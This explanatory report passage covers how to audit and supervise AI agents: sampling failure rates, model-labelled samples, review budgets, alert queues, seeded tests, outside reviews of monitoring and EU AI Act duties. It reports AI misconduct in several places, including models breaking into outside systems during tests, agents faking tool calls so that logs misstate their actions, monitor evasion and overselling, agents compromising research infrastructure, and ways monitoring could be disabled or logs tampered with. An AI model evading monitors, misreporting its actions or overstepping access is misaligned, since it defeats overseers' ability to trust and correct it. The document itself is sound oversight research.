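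The large difference between the two sources also shows how much a rate depends on whose sessions are in the sample. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) explains that SWE-chat's users chose to publish their logs, and all 20,574 sessions it analysed came from developers who had done so. Neither dataset is a random sample of coding work, and a larger one collected in the same way would not be either. An organisation that audits its own agents has an advantage because it can sample from all its sessions.

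### When a model labels the sample

Having a model judge the sampled items makes large samples affordable, but the model's errors enter the estimate. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that the image-sharing platform Pinterest runs every day to estimate what share of views go to rule-breaking content. If the true rate is θ, and the model recognises a share r of violations and wrongly flags a share f of harmless items, then

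measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

With a true rate of 0.1%, r of 90% and f of 0.1%, the measured rate is 0.19%, and about half of the apparent violations are false. The organisation can work backwards:

θ = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of f. To show that f is below 0.1%, people would have to check about 3,000 harmless items and find none that the model had wrongly flagged. This requires much of the human work that the model was supposed to save, although the organisation doesn't have to repeat all of it for every audit.

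*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their task, used a smaller check. Three people with AI research experience labelled 200 randomly chosen transcripts, and their majority verdict was the standard for assessing the model judge. A check of that size can work well for behaviour that appears in a third of sessions, but it is weak for rare behaviour. Even if a judge raised no false alarms on 200 harmless transcripts, its false-positive rate could still be 1.5%. If Transluce's judge had a rate that high, false positives could account for most of the 1.9%.

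Some failures are also hard for any judge to detect. Transluce had difficulty detecting agents that misled users by omission, because proving that an agent never ran a required review means checking the whole transcript.

### Sampling more where the risk is higher

A simple random sample spends nearly all of the reviewers' time on harmless items. Stratified sampling divides the items into groups, or strata, and samples some more heavily than others. YouTube does this with risk scores from a classifier. Barnett tested the method on an invented population in which 0.2% of views broke the rules, with a daily sample of 4,000:

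| Stratum | Share of views | Views that break the rules | Number sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 |
| No score available | 4% | 0.25% | 234 |

YouTube samples views from each stratum in proportion to W√(p(1 − p)), where W is the stratum's share of all views and p is its expected violation rate. This puts extra sampling where the result is least certain. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size. Without strata, YouTube would need to sample about 6,800 views to match that precision.

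The auditor has to undo the uneven sampling afterwards:

overall rate = sum over strata of W × (failures found ÷ items sampled)

Suppose a monitor gives 50,000 of a million agent actions a high risk score and the other 950,000 a low one. An auditor reviews 1,500 from each group and finds 15 failures among the high scores and one among the low. The estimated failure rate is 1% in the high-score group, or about 500 failures, and one in 1,500 in the low-score group, or about 633. The total is about 1,133, an overall rate of 0.11%. Dividing the 16 failures found by the 3,000 actions reviewed would give 0.53%, nearly five times too high, because it ignores the difference in size between the groups.

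*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that a bad classifier can make stratified sampling less efficient but can't bias it, because a person makes the final judgment on every sampled item. An auditor can therefore use a monitor's scores to choose what to review without trusting them.

Pinterest gives every item its own chance of selection instead of sorting items into a few groups. The chance is proportional to the item's views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant. Each sampled item is weighted by the inverse of its chance, so an item ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much. Across three policy areas, the risk scores raised the share of violations in Pinterest's sample by 6 to 11.4 times. An audit of agent actions would usually leave out the views and count each action once.

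Leaning too hard on the scores backfires. Dobi and colleagues simulated this by raising the score to higher and higher powers. Using the plain score made the 95% interval 46% narrower than ignoring it. Using the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score, because a few unlikely items carried enormous weights. They track this problem with the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

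With the fourth power, it fell to about 1% of the number of items reviewed.

The invented audit has the same weakness. The single failure found among the low scores stands for 633 failures, while each one found among the high scores stands for 33. If the auditor had by chance not drawn that low-scoring failure, the estimate would have dropped from 1,133 to 500. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports such errors in estimates of how often language models produce rare failures. Its method samples under conditions that make failures more common, then weights the results to correct for this. When those conditions missed many of the failures the model actually produced, the weighted estimates were far too low, or far too high if one rare failure turned up once.

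For this reason, some draws should ignore the scores. If 20% of draws are random, every item keeps at least a fifth of the chance it would have in a simple random sample, so no failure can count for more than five times its normal weight. Random draws can also show the auditor kinds of failure that nobody thought to describe to the monitor. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines both approaches by dividing items into strata, which protects against badly calibrated scores, and weighting by risk within each stratum.

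### Deciding when to stop

Extending an audit after a bad result raises the risk of wrongly passing the agents. Suppose a team wants 95% confidence that fewer than one action in 1,000 is harmful, and plans to pass its agents if 2,995 sampled actions are all clean. The auditor finds one harmful action, so the team extends the sample to 4,744, the size at which one harmful action would still support the same claim. If the true rate is exactly one in 1,000, the agents have a 5% chance of passing the first check and a 2.6% chance of failing it but passing the second. The extension therefore raises the risk of a wrong pass from 5% to 7.6%, and each further extension would raise it more.

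The team can avoid this by planning both checks in advance and splitting the risk equally between them. It would then need about 3,700 actions with no failures, or 5,600 with one.

Some statistical tests let an auditor check the results after every item, but they can be very slow to reach a decision. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) simulated audits that had to decide whether to deploy an agent, hold it back or declare the evidence insufficient. One rule used Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that works for any failure rate. After 1,000 observations, all the simulations with a safe agent and 99.6% of those with a harmful one were still undecided under this rule. The bound is cautious because it doesn't get tighter when failures are rare. Even if the auditor checks only once, after 1,000 items, the margin is about four percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000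 from zero.

### Failures that a sample is unlikely to reach

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests should have been cut off from the internet, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic had found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts from tests that it believed could have had internet access. It later discovered that this set was incomplete, and the missing transcripts contained the fourth.

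The company then scanned 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The four incidents consisted of seven test runs, all in tests built by the same outside partner.

A random sample of 3,000 transcripts would have had about a 0.004% chance of including at least one of the seven bad ones among 481 million. For a 95% chance, auditors would have had to draw 167 million. A search worked because Anthropic knew what to look for. A random sample limited to that partner's tests would have had much better odds than one drawn from all the transcripts.

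Risk scores might not have helped either. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the most serious incident. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Reviewers who used that monitor's scores to choose what to read would have sampled least from the incident it missed.

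A sample also can't include anything missing from the log. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's internal monitoring did not cover agents outside Claude Code and missed all calls by subagents. The same paper describes an incident at OpenAI in which agents learned to fake their tool calls. The commands in the transcripts no longer matched what the agents had done, so even an auditor who read every transcript could get the wrong rate.

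Before drawing a sample, a team should compare its log with records that the agents can't change. The provider's bill shows how many tokens the agents used, and the operating system's records show which programs ran. If the log accounts for only 80% of the tokens on the bill, the audit covers at most about 80% of the work.

### Published estimates from online platforms

Online platforms have run large-scale sampling audits for years. YouTube estimated that 0.18% of views in the first quarter of 2021 went to videos that broke its rules, with a margin of 0.01 percentage points. Trained people review the sampled videos, and YouTube adjusts the sample sizes daily using the violation rates of the previous 90 days. Barnett suggested comparing these rates with those from shorter periods, because a 90-day average can hide a recent change.

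Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) show why a change in such a figure needs an explanation. The share of Facebook views that went to violent and graphic content fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%, which Meta credits to changes in its detection technology. On Instagram, the figure for nudity and sexual activity appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributes to new training that changed how reviewers labelled the samples. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records a slight rise in YouTube's rate in 2025 after the company tightened its rules on gambling.

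When a team that audits agents rewrites its definition of a failure or replaces the model that labels its sample, the measured failure rate can change even if the agents' behaviour hasn't. To check for this, the team can keep a fixed set of old transcripts and label them again with the new definition or model. If the failure rate in the old set rises too, at least part of the apparent increase comes from the labelling.

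Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) separately reports how often the company's enforcement is correct, which averaged about 91% on Facebook at the end of June 2026. An agent team also needs both kinds of measurement.

The comparison fails on scale. At 4,000 views a day, the figure Barnett used, YouTube samples about 364,000 views a quarter, more than seven times the number of actions the example team's agents take in that time. It also fails because a single agent action can delete a database. One more view of a bad video usually does limited damage, so a platform can reasonably manage an average. A reviewer can also usually judge a video by watching it. An agent's mistake can be harder to judge because it may depend on a web page that has since changed.

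### Risk-limiting audits in elections

Election officials use samples to check a particular result rather than to estimate an average. In a risk-limiting audit, they examine randomly chosen paper ballots by hand until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) defines the risk limit as the greatest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome.

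*A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) reports pilot audits in more than 50 elections since 2008, across 14 US states and Denmark. Early trials described in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) were inexpensive and manageable. However, the researchers found the calculations complex and suggested that simpler methods might be worthwhile even if they required some extra counting.

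The number of ballots an election audit must check depends on how close the election was. In the simplest kind of audit, it grows roughly with the inverse square of the winning margin, according to *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017), so halving the margin requires about four times as many ballots. An audit can be small when the margin is wide because a few miscounted ballots would not change the winner. Audits of AI agents can't be small for the same reason if a single failure matters.

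Officials also have to know how many ballots exist and where they are. According to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026), an audit can lose its guarantee if the listed batch sizes are wrong by about as much as the winning margin. An incomplete agent log has the same effect, and the missing share may be much larger than a few per cent.

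An organisation can set the acceptable risk and the stopping rule before it sees any results, as election audits do, but it usually can't fall back on the full hand count that makes their guarantee possible. Few teams could read every session, and unlike a count of clearly marked ballots, a full review might not settle which conclusions were wrong. If the sample looks bad, a more practical response is to restrict what the agents may do until the team finds the cause.

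## Dividing a fixed review budget and testing the result

Taint labels, monitors and audits all create work for people, who have to answer requests, check alerts and read sampled sessions. A team with a fixed number of review hours should decide in advance how to divide them. Otherwise urgent requests tend to use up the time, and nobody does the audits.

### Ranking actions by severity and reversibility

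The division starts with what the agents are able to do:

1. List every kind of action that the agents' tools allow.
2. For each kind, write down the worst plausible result and whether the team could undo it before it harmed anyone.
3. Decide whether a person must approve every such action, a monitor may settle it, or it can run unchecked and appear only in audits.
4. Reserve time for reviewing plans, answering alerts and auditing random sessions.

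A simple version of the third step might look like this:

| | The team could undo it in time | The team could not undo it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm is possible | A monitor decides and a person checks its alerts (changing the settings of a live service) | A person approves every one (paying a supplier, deleting customer data, publishing a release) |
| Only minor harm is possible | It runs, and people see a sample (editing a file in the project folder) | A monitor decides (emailing a colleague) |

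Whether an action is reversible depends on how soon somebody notices it. Cline could replace its bad release, but only after about 4,000 downloads. A team that takes a day to read its alerts should therefore put more actions in the right-hand column than a team that takes ten minutes.

Whether an action can be reversed also depends on what else the agent can reach. Jarmak describes a database incident in which one failure could affect both the live data and the recovery data. A deletion is reversible only if the agent can't touch the backup, and a warning in the agent's instructions doesn't remove its ability to delete data.

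Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses a similar division for the company's own agents. It discusses reversible and irreversible threats separately, and it lists measures that block an action, such as isolated test environments and code review, separately from monitoring that happens afterwards.

Teams will want to supervise agents' actions less as the agents improve. Jarmak recommends reducing supervision for one class of action at a time, because a good record in one class is not evidence about another. An agent that has edited files safely for a year may still be careless with payments. Jarmak would also keep a minimum set of actions that always need approval.

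The table doesn't cover corrupted conclusions, which may involve no risky action. For those, the team can rank results by how people will use them. A figure in a public financial statement deserves a check against its source, while the team can usually leave a figure in an internal draft unchecked unless the audit happens to select it.

### Ten review hours for 400 tasks

A hypothetical team's agents complete 400 tasks a day with 39 tool calls each, or 15,600 calls in total. A monitor checks every call, and the team has ten hours a day for human review. All of these figures are invented, but the monitor's false-positive rate of 0.4% is the one Anthropic reported for auto mode.

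| Use of time | Assumptions | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 0.4% of 15,600 calls is about 62, at 3 minutes each | 3.1 |
| Random audits | 20 transcripts at 15 minutes each | 5.0 |
| Real alerts, required approvals and plans | What remains | 1.9 |
| Total | | 10.0 |

The last 1.9 hours, or 113 minutes, must cover investigations, approvals and plan reviews. If one action in 3,900 is harmful, the agents take four harmful actions a day and the monitor catches about three. Investigating those at ten minutes each takes roughly 33 minutes. Fifteen required approvals at two minutes each take another 30. The remaining 50 minutes are enough to read 25 plans, so 375 of the 400 tasks start before anyone has read the plan. The team should pick the 25 by the stakes of the task, since correcting a plan can prevent many bad actions.

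In fifteen minutes, a reviewer can compare 39 actions with the user's instruction and look at one or two things that seem odd, but can't read everything the agent read. At 100,000 new tokens per session, one full reading takes 5.25 hours, as long as 21 short audits. A reasonable compromise is to read one session a week in full and do 79 short audits instead of 100.

The monitor misses about 0.7 harmful actions a day. Auditors see 5% of sessions, so even perfect auditors would find a missed action only about once every 29 working days.

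Doubling the number of agents also doubles the calls, false alarms, real alerts and approvals. False alarms alone would take 6.2 hours. Adding five hours of audits would put the team over budget before anyone approves a payment or reads a plan. Doing everything to the same standard would take 15 hours.

The audits are the only item that doesn't need to grow. Twenty random transcripts a day measure the failure rate about as precisely for 800 tasks as for 400, although the same rate now means twice as many failures. But audits are the easiest item to cut, because no agent is waiting for them. Dropping them would bring the total back to exactly ten hours and leave the team unable to tell what its monitor was missing. If the team kept the audits and cut the time spent on alerts instead, reviewers would have about 35 seconds for each false alarm rather than three minutes.

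A better response is to send people fewer false alarms. If fixed rules settled three quarters of the 31,200 calls, and the 0.4% rate held for the rest, there would be 31 false alarms and the whole budget would come to 10.3 hours. The rate might be higher, though, because the calls that rules can't settle are more likely to look suspicious.

### Queues

A budget that balances over a day can still leave alerts waiting, because they don't arrive at even intervals. In the simplest queueing model, alerts arrive at random, one reviewer handles them in order, and each takes a random time with an average of s. Utilisation, ρ, is the share of the reviewer's time that the alerts take up. On average, a new alert finds ρ/(1 − ρ) others ahead of it, including the one the reviewer is working on. Adding the time for the new alert itself gives

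average time in the system = s × ρ/(1 − ρ) + s = s/(1 − ρ)

When a reviewer is busy 80% of the time, an alert that takes three minutes to judge takes an average of 15 minutes from arrival to decision. At 95%, the average is an hour. A manager who adds work to fill the idle fifth of a reviewer's day would therefore make alerts wait much longer.

Suppose the example team's two reviewers take turns on duty, so that one of them is available throughout the ten hours and drops any other work when an alert arrives. Counting only false alarms, the formula gives:

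| Tasks a day | False alarms | Share of the ten hours | Average time until a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 62 | 31% | 4 minutes |
| 800 | 125 | 62% | 8 minutes |
| 1,200 | 187 | 94% | 47 minutes |

Beyond about 1,280 tasks a day, alerts arrive faster than one person can answer them, so the queue never clears. At 400 tasks, the delays are this short only because audits and plans can wait. If the reviewer finished each 15-minute audit before answering new alerts, many alerts would wait longer than they take to judge.

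Waits in real queues are usually longer than the model predicts. The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently, but one broken tool can set off 30 in a minute. Agents may also run overnight, when nobody is on duty, so an alert that arrives at the end of the ten staffed hours waits 14 hours for the next shift. The agent loses time if the harness holds the action until someone decides, but if the action goes ahead, harm can spread before anyone reviews the alert.

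### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers in human-robot interaction, among them Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, faced a similar problem in the early 2000s with people who controlled several robots. They used the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can operate effectively at the same time. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person needs to get it going again:

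fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If an agent works for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention, one person can run six agents, because the 20 minutes that one agent spends working is enough time to attend to the other five.

Mary Cummings and colleagues later added waiting time to the interaction time in the denominator, because an operator may be busy when a robot needs help. If each agent waits an average of four minutes, the fan-out drops from 6 to 20 ÷ (4 + 4) + 1, or 3.5.

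Teams can estimate both times from their own logs. Over a six-month period at OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Long tasks therefore still take up people's attention, but a team would also need to know how long each intervention lasted.

Fan-out is a poor guide to safety. Neglect time measures how long a machine stays useful, and an agent can be useful for hours and then delete a database in a second. The formula also gives a higher number when people review carelessly. The example team has ten hours for 400 tasks, an average of 90 seconds each. With a neglect time of 20 minutes, that gives a fan-out of 14, but the team would have to measure its detection rate to know whether 90 seconds is enough.

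### Slowing agents to match review

When review hours can't grow, the team can limit the agents instead. Its budget has a fixed part, the five hours of audits, and a part that grows by 45 seconds with each task. The largest number of tasks it can supervise is therefore

(review hours − 5) × 60 ÷ 0.75

Ten hours of review is enough for 400 tasks. If a reviewer is ill and only eight hours are available, the number falls to 240. The audits take five hours either way, so cutting review time by a fifth cuts the number of tasks by 40%.

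The harness should also stop launching new tasks when the alert queue reaches a set length, because a daily limit won't prevent a mid-morning rush. Twenty waiting alerts at three minutes each mean an hour's delay. Retries need a limit too. Jarmak points out that in computing systems, unrestricted retries add load exactly when capacity has fallen. An agent that keeps trying variations on a blocked action can similarly add work for a reviewer who is already behind.

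The argument for throttling is that work nobody can check isn't finished, and later agents may build on it before anyone reviews it. But throttling also delays work, and for a prototype that no customer will use, the delay may well do more harm than review would prevent. That is a reason to exempt low-stakes work openly, by putting it in the class that people only sample.

OpenAI slowed some of its work in summer 2026 so its safeguards could catch up. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: a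 security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

OpenAI spent part of the pause expanding its monitoring coverage. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. For models above a certain capability, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. Since August 7, it has also required monitoring of any use of Astra with tools. The new system is a cascade in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to slower automated investigators.

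The people at the end of the cascade follow a stricter rule than in most organisations. When the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI therefore loses computing time when reviewers are too overloaded to check an alert, but letting work continue by default would let the harm continue too.

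Restrictions on one kind of agent can move work to another. Among the training runs OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the week after the August 7 restrictions, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%. That increase made up for about 85% of the drop. If a team limits only its most capable agent, work may shift in the same way, leaving reviewers with nearly as much to check as before. A limit on total review time avoids this because it covers every agent's work.

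### Whether checking will stay scarce

Throttling makes sense as long as human review is the bottleneck. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that human review will be the main limit on an economy run largely by agents. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but human time and the wait for feedback limit how far the cost of verifying the result can fall. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and the value of the agents' work depends on the part that people can check.

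Catalini and colleagues think this explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code were the first AI products to spread, since a person can check each in seconds. They also expect companies to deploy agents without adequate checks, because they keep the gains while others bear some of the risk. The supply of reviewers may also shrink, because junior staff learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that agents are taking over, and experts who write down what they know help train their own replacements.

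Machines can check work too. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so that its safeguards can grow along with capability. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. If that ratio held, doubling the number of agents would require twice as much monitoring hardware, but not twice as many people.

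The example team already depends on the second stage of auto mode's monitor. The first stage alone wrongly flags 8.5% of ordinary actions, which would give the team 1,326 false alarms and 66 hours of work a day. Adding the second stage cuts that to 62 false alarms and 3.1 hours.

Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the two may share blind spots. Kohli's finding that nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes supports this. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also supports it, reporting from the institute's own tests that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. In auto mode, the second stage removed the false alarms but also raised the miss rate.

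How much automation helps depends on the work. Reid and colleagues note that programs can verify much of what software agents produce and that errors show up quickly, while checking legal work takes a qualified lawyer. A payment system can compare an invoice with a supplier record, but no program can determine whether a market forecast is based on a sensible reading of the sources.

Human checking doesn't have to grow in step with what agents do, so the economic argument is too strong if it implies otherwise. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) describes the time a person needs for a check as fixed by biology, but a tool that displays the source beside the claim can shorten it. The 20 daily audits, which test whether the automated checks work, don't have to increase when the tasks do. Some human checking must remain, because without it nobody would know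 how much to trust the automated checks.

### Testing the arrangement

A review budget sets out how people are supposed to spend their time. A team can use four measures to test regularly whether this plan catches problems.

**Seeded cases** are known problems that the team inserts on purpose. The team might add one a day to the alert queue, such as a request to upload a password file, and one a week to the transcripts for audit, such as a fix based on an outdated comment. The request should look convincing to the reviewer, but the harness must block the action even if the reviewer approves it. The team then measures what share of each kind of problem reviewers catch.

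One month of seeded cases gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers catch 16 of 20, their rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 58% to 92%. This is enough to rule out a team that approves everything by reflex, but detecting a moderate decline takes several months of data. The test also has to measure how often reviewers approve ordinary false alarms, because a reviewer who refuses everything would score 100% on the seeded cases.

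Past incidents make good seeded cases for the monitor. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a long-running model after it behaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI then built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it, and tested the monitor by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. Replays show whether an old failure would get through again, but to find new ones a team also needs someone who tries to get past the monitor.

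**Alert delay.** The team should record when the action happened, when the monitor raised the alert, when a person opened it and when the agent stopped. An organisation that reports only how quickly it raises alerts could miss its biggest delay. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI case in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Most of the delay came after the review began, so a faster monitor would have made almost no difference.

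Delay can be much longer for problems that raise no alert. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that one of the company's four break-ins happened in January and that the company found the transcripts only in August, while gathering material to share with METR.

Rein also argues that organisations should protect the systems that record and display agents' behaviour as carefully as other critical security systems, because a capable agent might try to tamper with them. The team can use a seeded case to test this too, by having a test agent try to switch off its own logging and seeing whether anybody notices.

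For each problem an auditor finds, the team should record the action's class and whether the monitor had flagged it. If a harmful action turns up in a class that runs unchecked, that class should be ranked higher.

The team also needs to interpret audits that find nothing. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe monitor evasion and overselling in around 2% of sessions each. At that rate, the example team's 100 audits a week should turn up about two cases of each behaviour, and there is a 13% chance of finding no cases of a given behaviour in a week. Finding none in a month would be very unlikely unless the team's agents behave better than average or its auditors miss cases. The team can use seeded transcripts to distinguish between these two explanations.

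**Changed outcomes.** The team should count how often a reviewer refuses an action, edits a plan or stops an agent. A count of zero is ambiguous without the results from seeded cases. If reviewers changed nothing in 1,000 approvals but caught 18 of 20 seeded cases, the actions were probably fine. If they missed most of the seeded cases, their approvals are very weak evidence that the actions were fine.

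A reviewer's objection may also have no effect. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, where someone can record a rejection but the action can still run, from an effective gate, where the decision controls what the system can do next. A reviewer can test this in a few minutes by rejecting a harmless action and having somebody check that it didn't happen.

The team should decide beforehand how to respond to a bad result. For instance, it might cut the number of tasks by a third whenever reviewers catch fewer than 70% of the cases seeded that quarter. Without such a rule, the team can easily explain away a poor score when the agents are busy and customers are waiting.

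### An outside review of Anthropic's monitoring

Outsiders can also test an arrangement, but only with what the organisation lets them see. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' intentions was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

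A team with a clean record benefits from knowing whether its oversight prevented harm or its agents weren't yet capable of causing much. If nothing has gone wrong because the agents have limited capabilities, the record is little evidence that the oversight works, and it could become worthless as soon as the team adopts a more capable model.

According to a blog post about *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), roughly half of the tokens from Anthropic's internal agents pass through its monitor at some point. A second stage removes false positives and sends about 50 sessions a week to researchers. At 15 minutes per session, reviewing them would take a manageable two and a half hours each workday. But even if the monitor caught 90% of the problems in the half it read, its effective coverage would be only 45%.

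The same post says there were simple ways to disable the monitoring, but Anthropic described them only in the unredacted version. Evidence missing from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. A METR employee had also spent three weeks in February and March attacking the system and found several new weaknesses that a count of alerts could not have revealed. Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

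The October review was much lighter. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but not check it against transcripts. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Cotra (2026) complains more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. Reporting coverage, detection rates on seeded cases and alert delays would be a start, because another organisation could measure the same things in the same way.

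### Duties under the EU AI Act

For AI systems that the European Union classes as high-risk, some of this is a legal duty. Three articles of the EU AI Act matter most:

- Article 12 requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates.
- Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system.
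- Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious enough risk, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

None of the three sets a minimum coverage or detection rate. Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. With limited exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match. But an organisation would have trouble showing that its overseers have authority if the actions they reject run anyway. It would also have little evidence that its oversight is effective if it had never tested its reviewers. The six-month minimum also limits how soon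 a deployer can delete logs to protect privacy.

These duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on July 27, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new dates cover the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include all three articles. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the duties now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, the date is August 2, 2028.

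Many agents will fall outside these rules. The stand-alone category covers particular uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It would normally include an agent that ranks job applicants, but not one that fixes bugs in a company's website. Article 4 already imposes a lighter duty that applies more widely. Lewis Silkin describes it as a requirement to take measures that support AI literacy among staff who operate AI systems, without guaranteeing that each person reaches a particular level.
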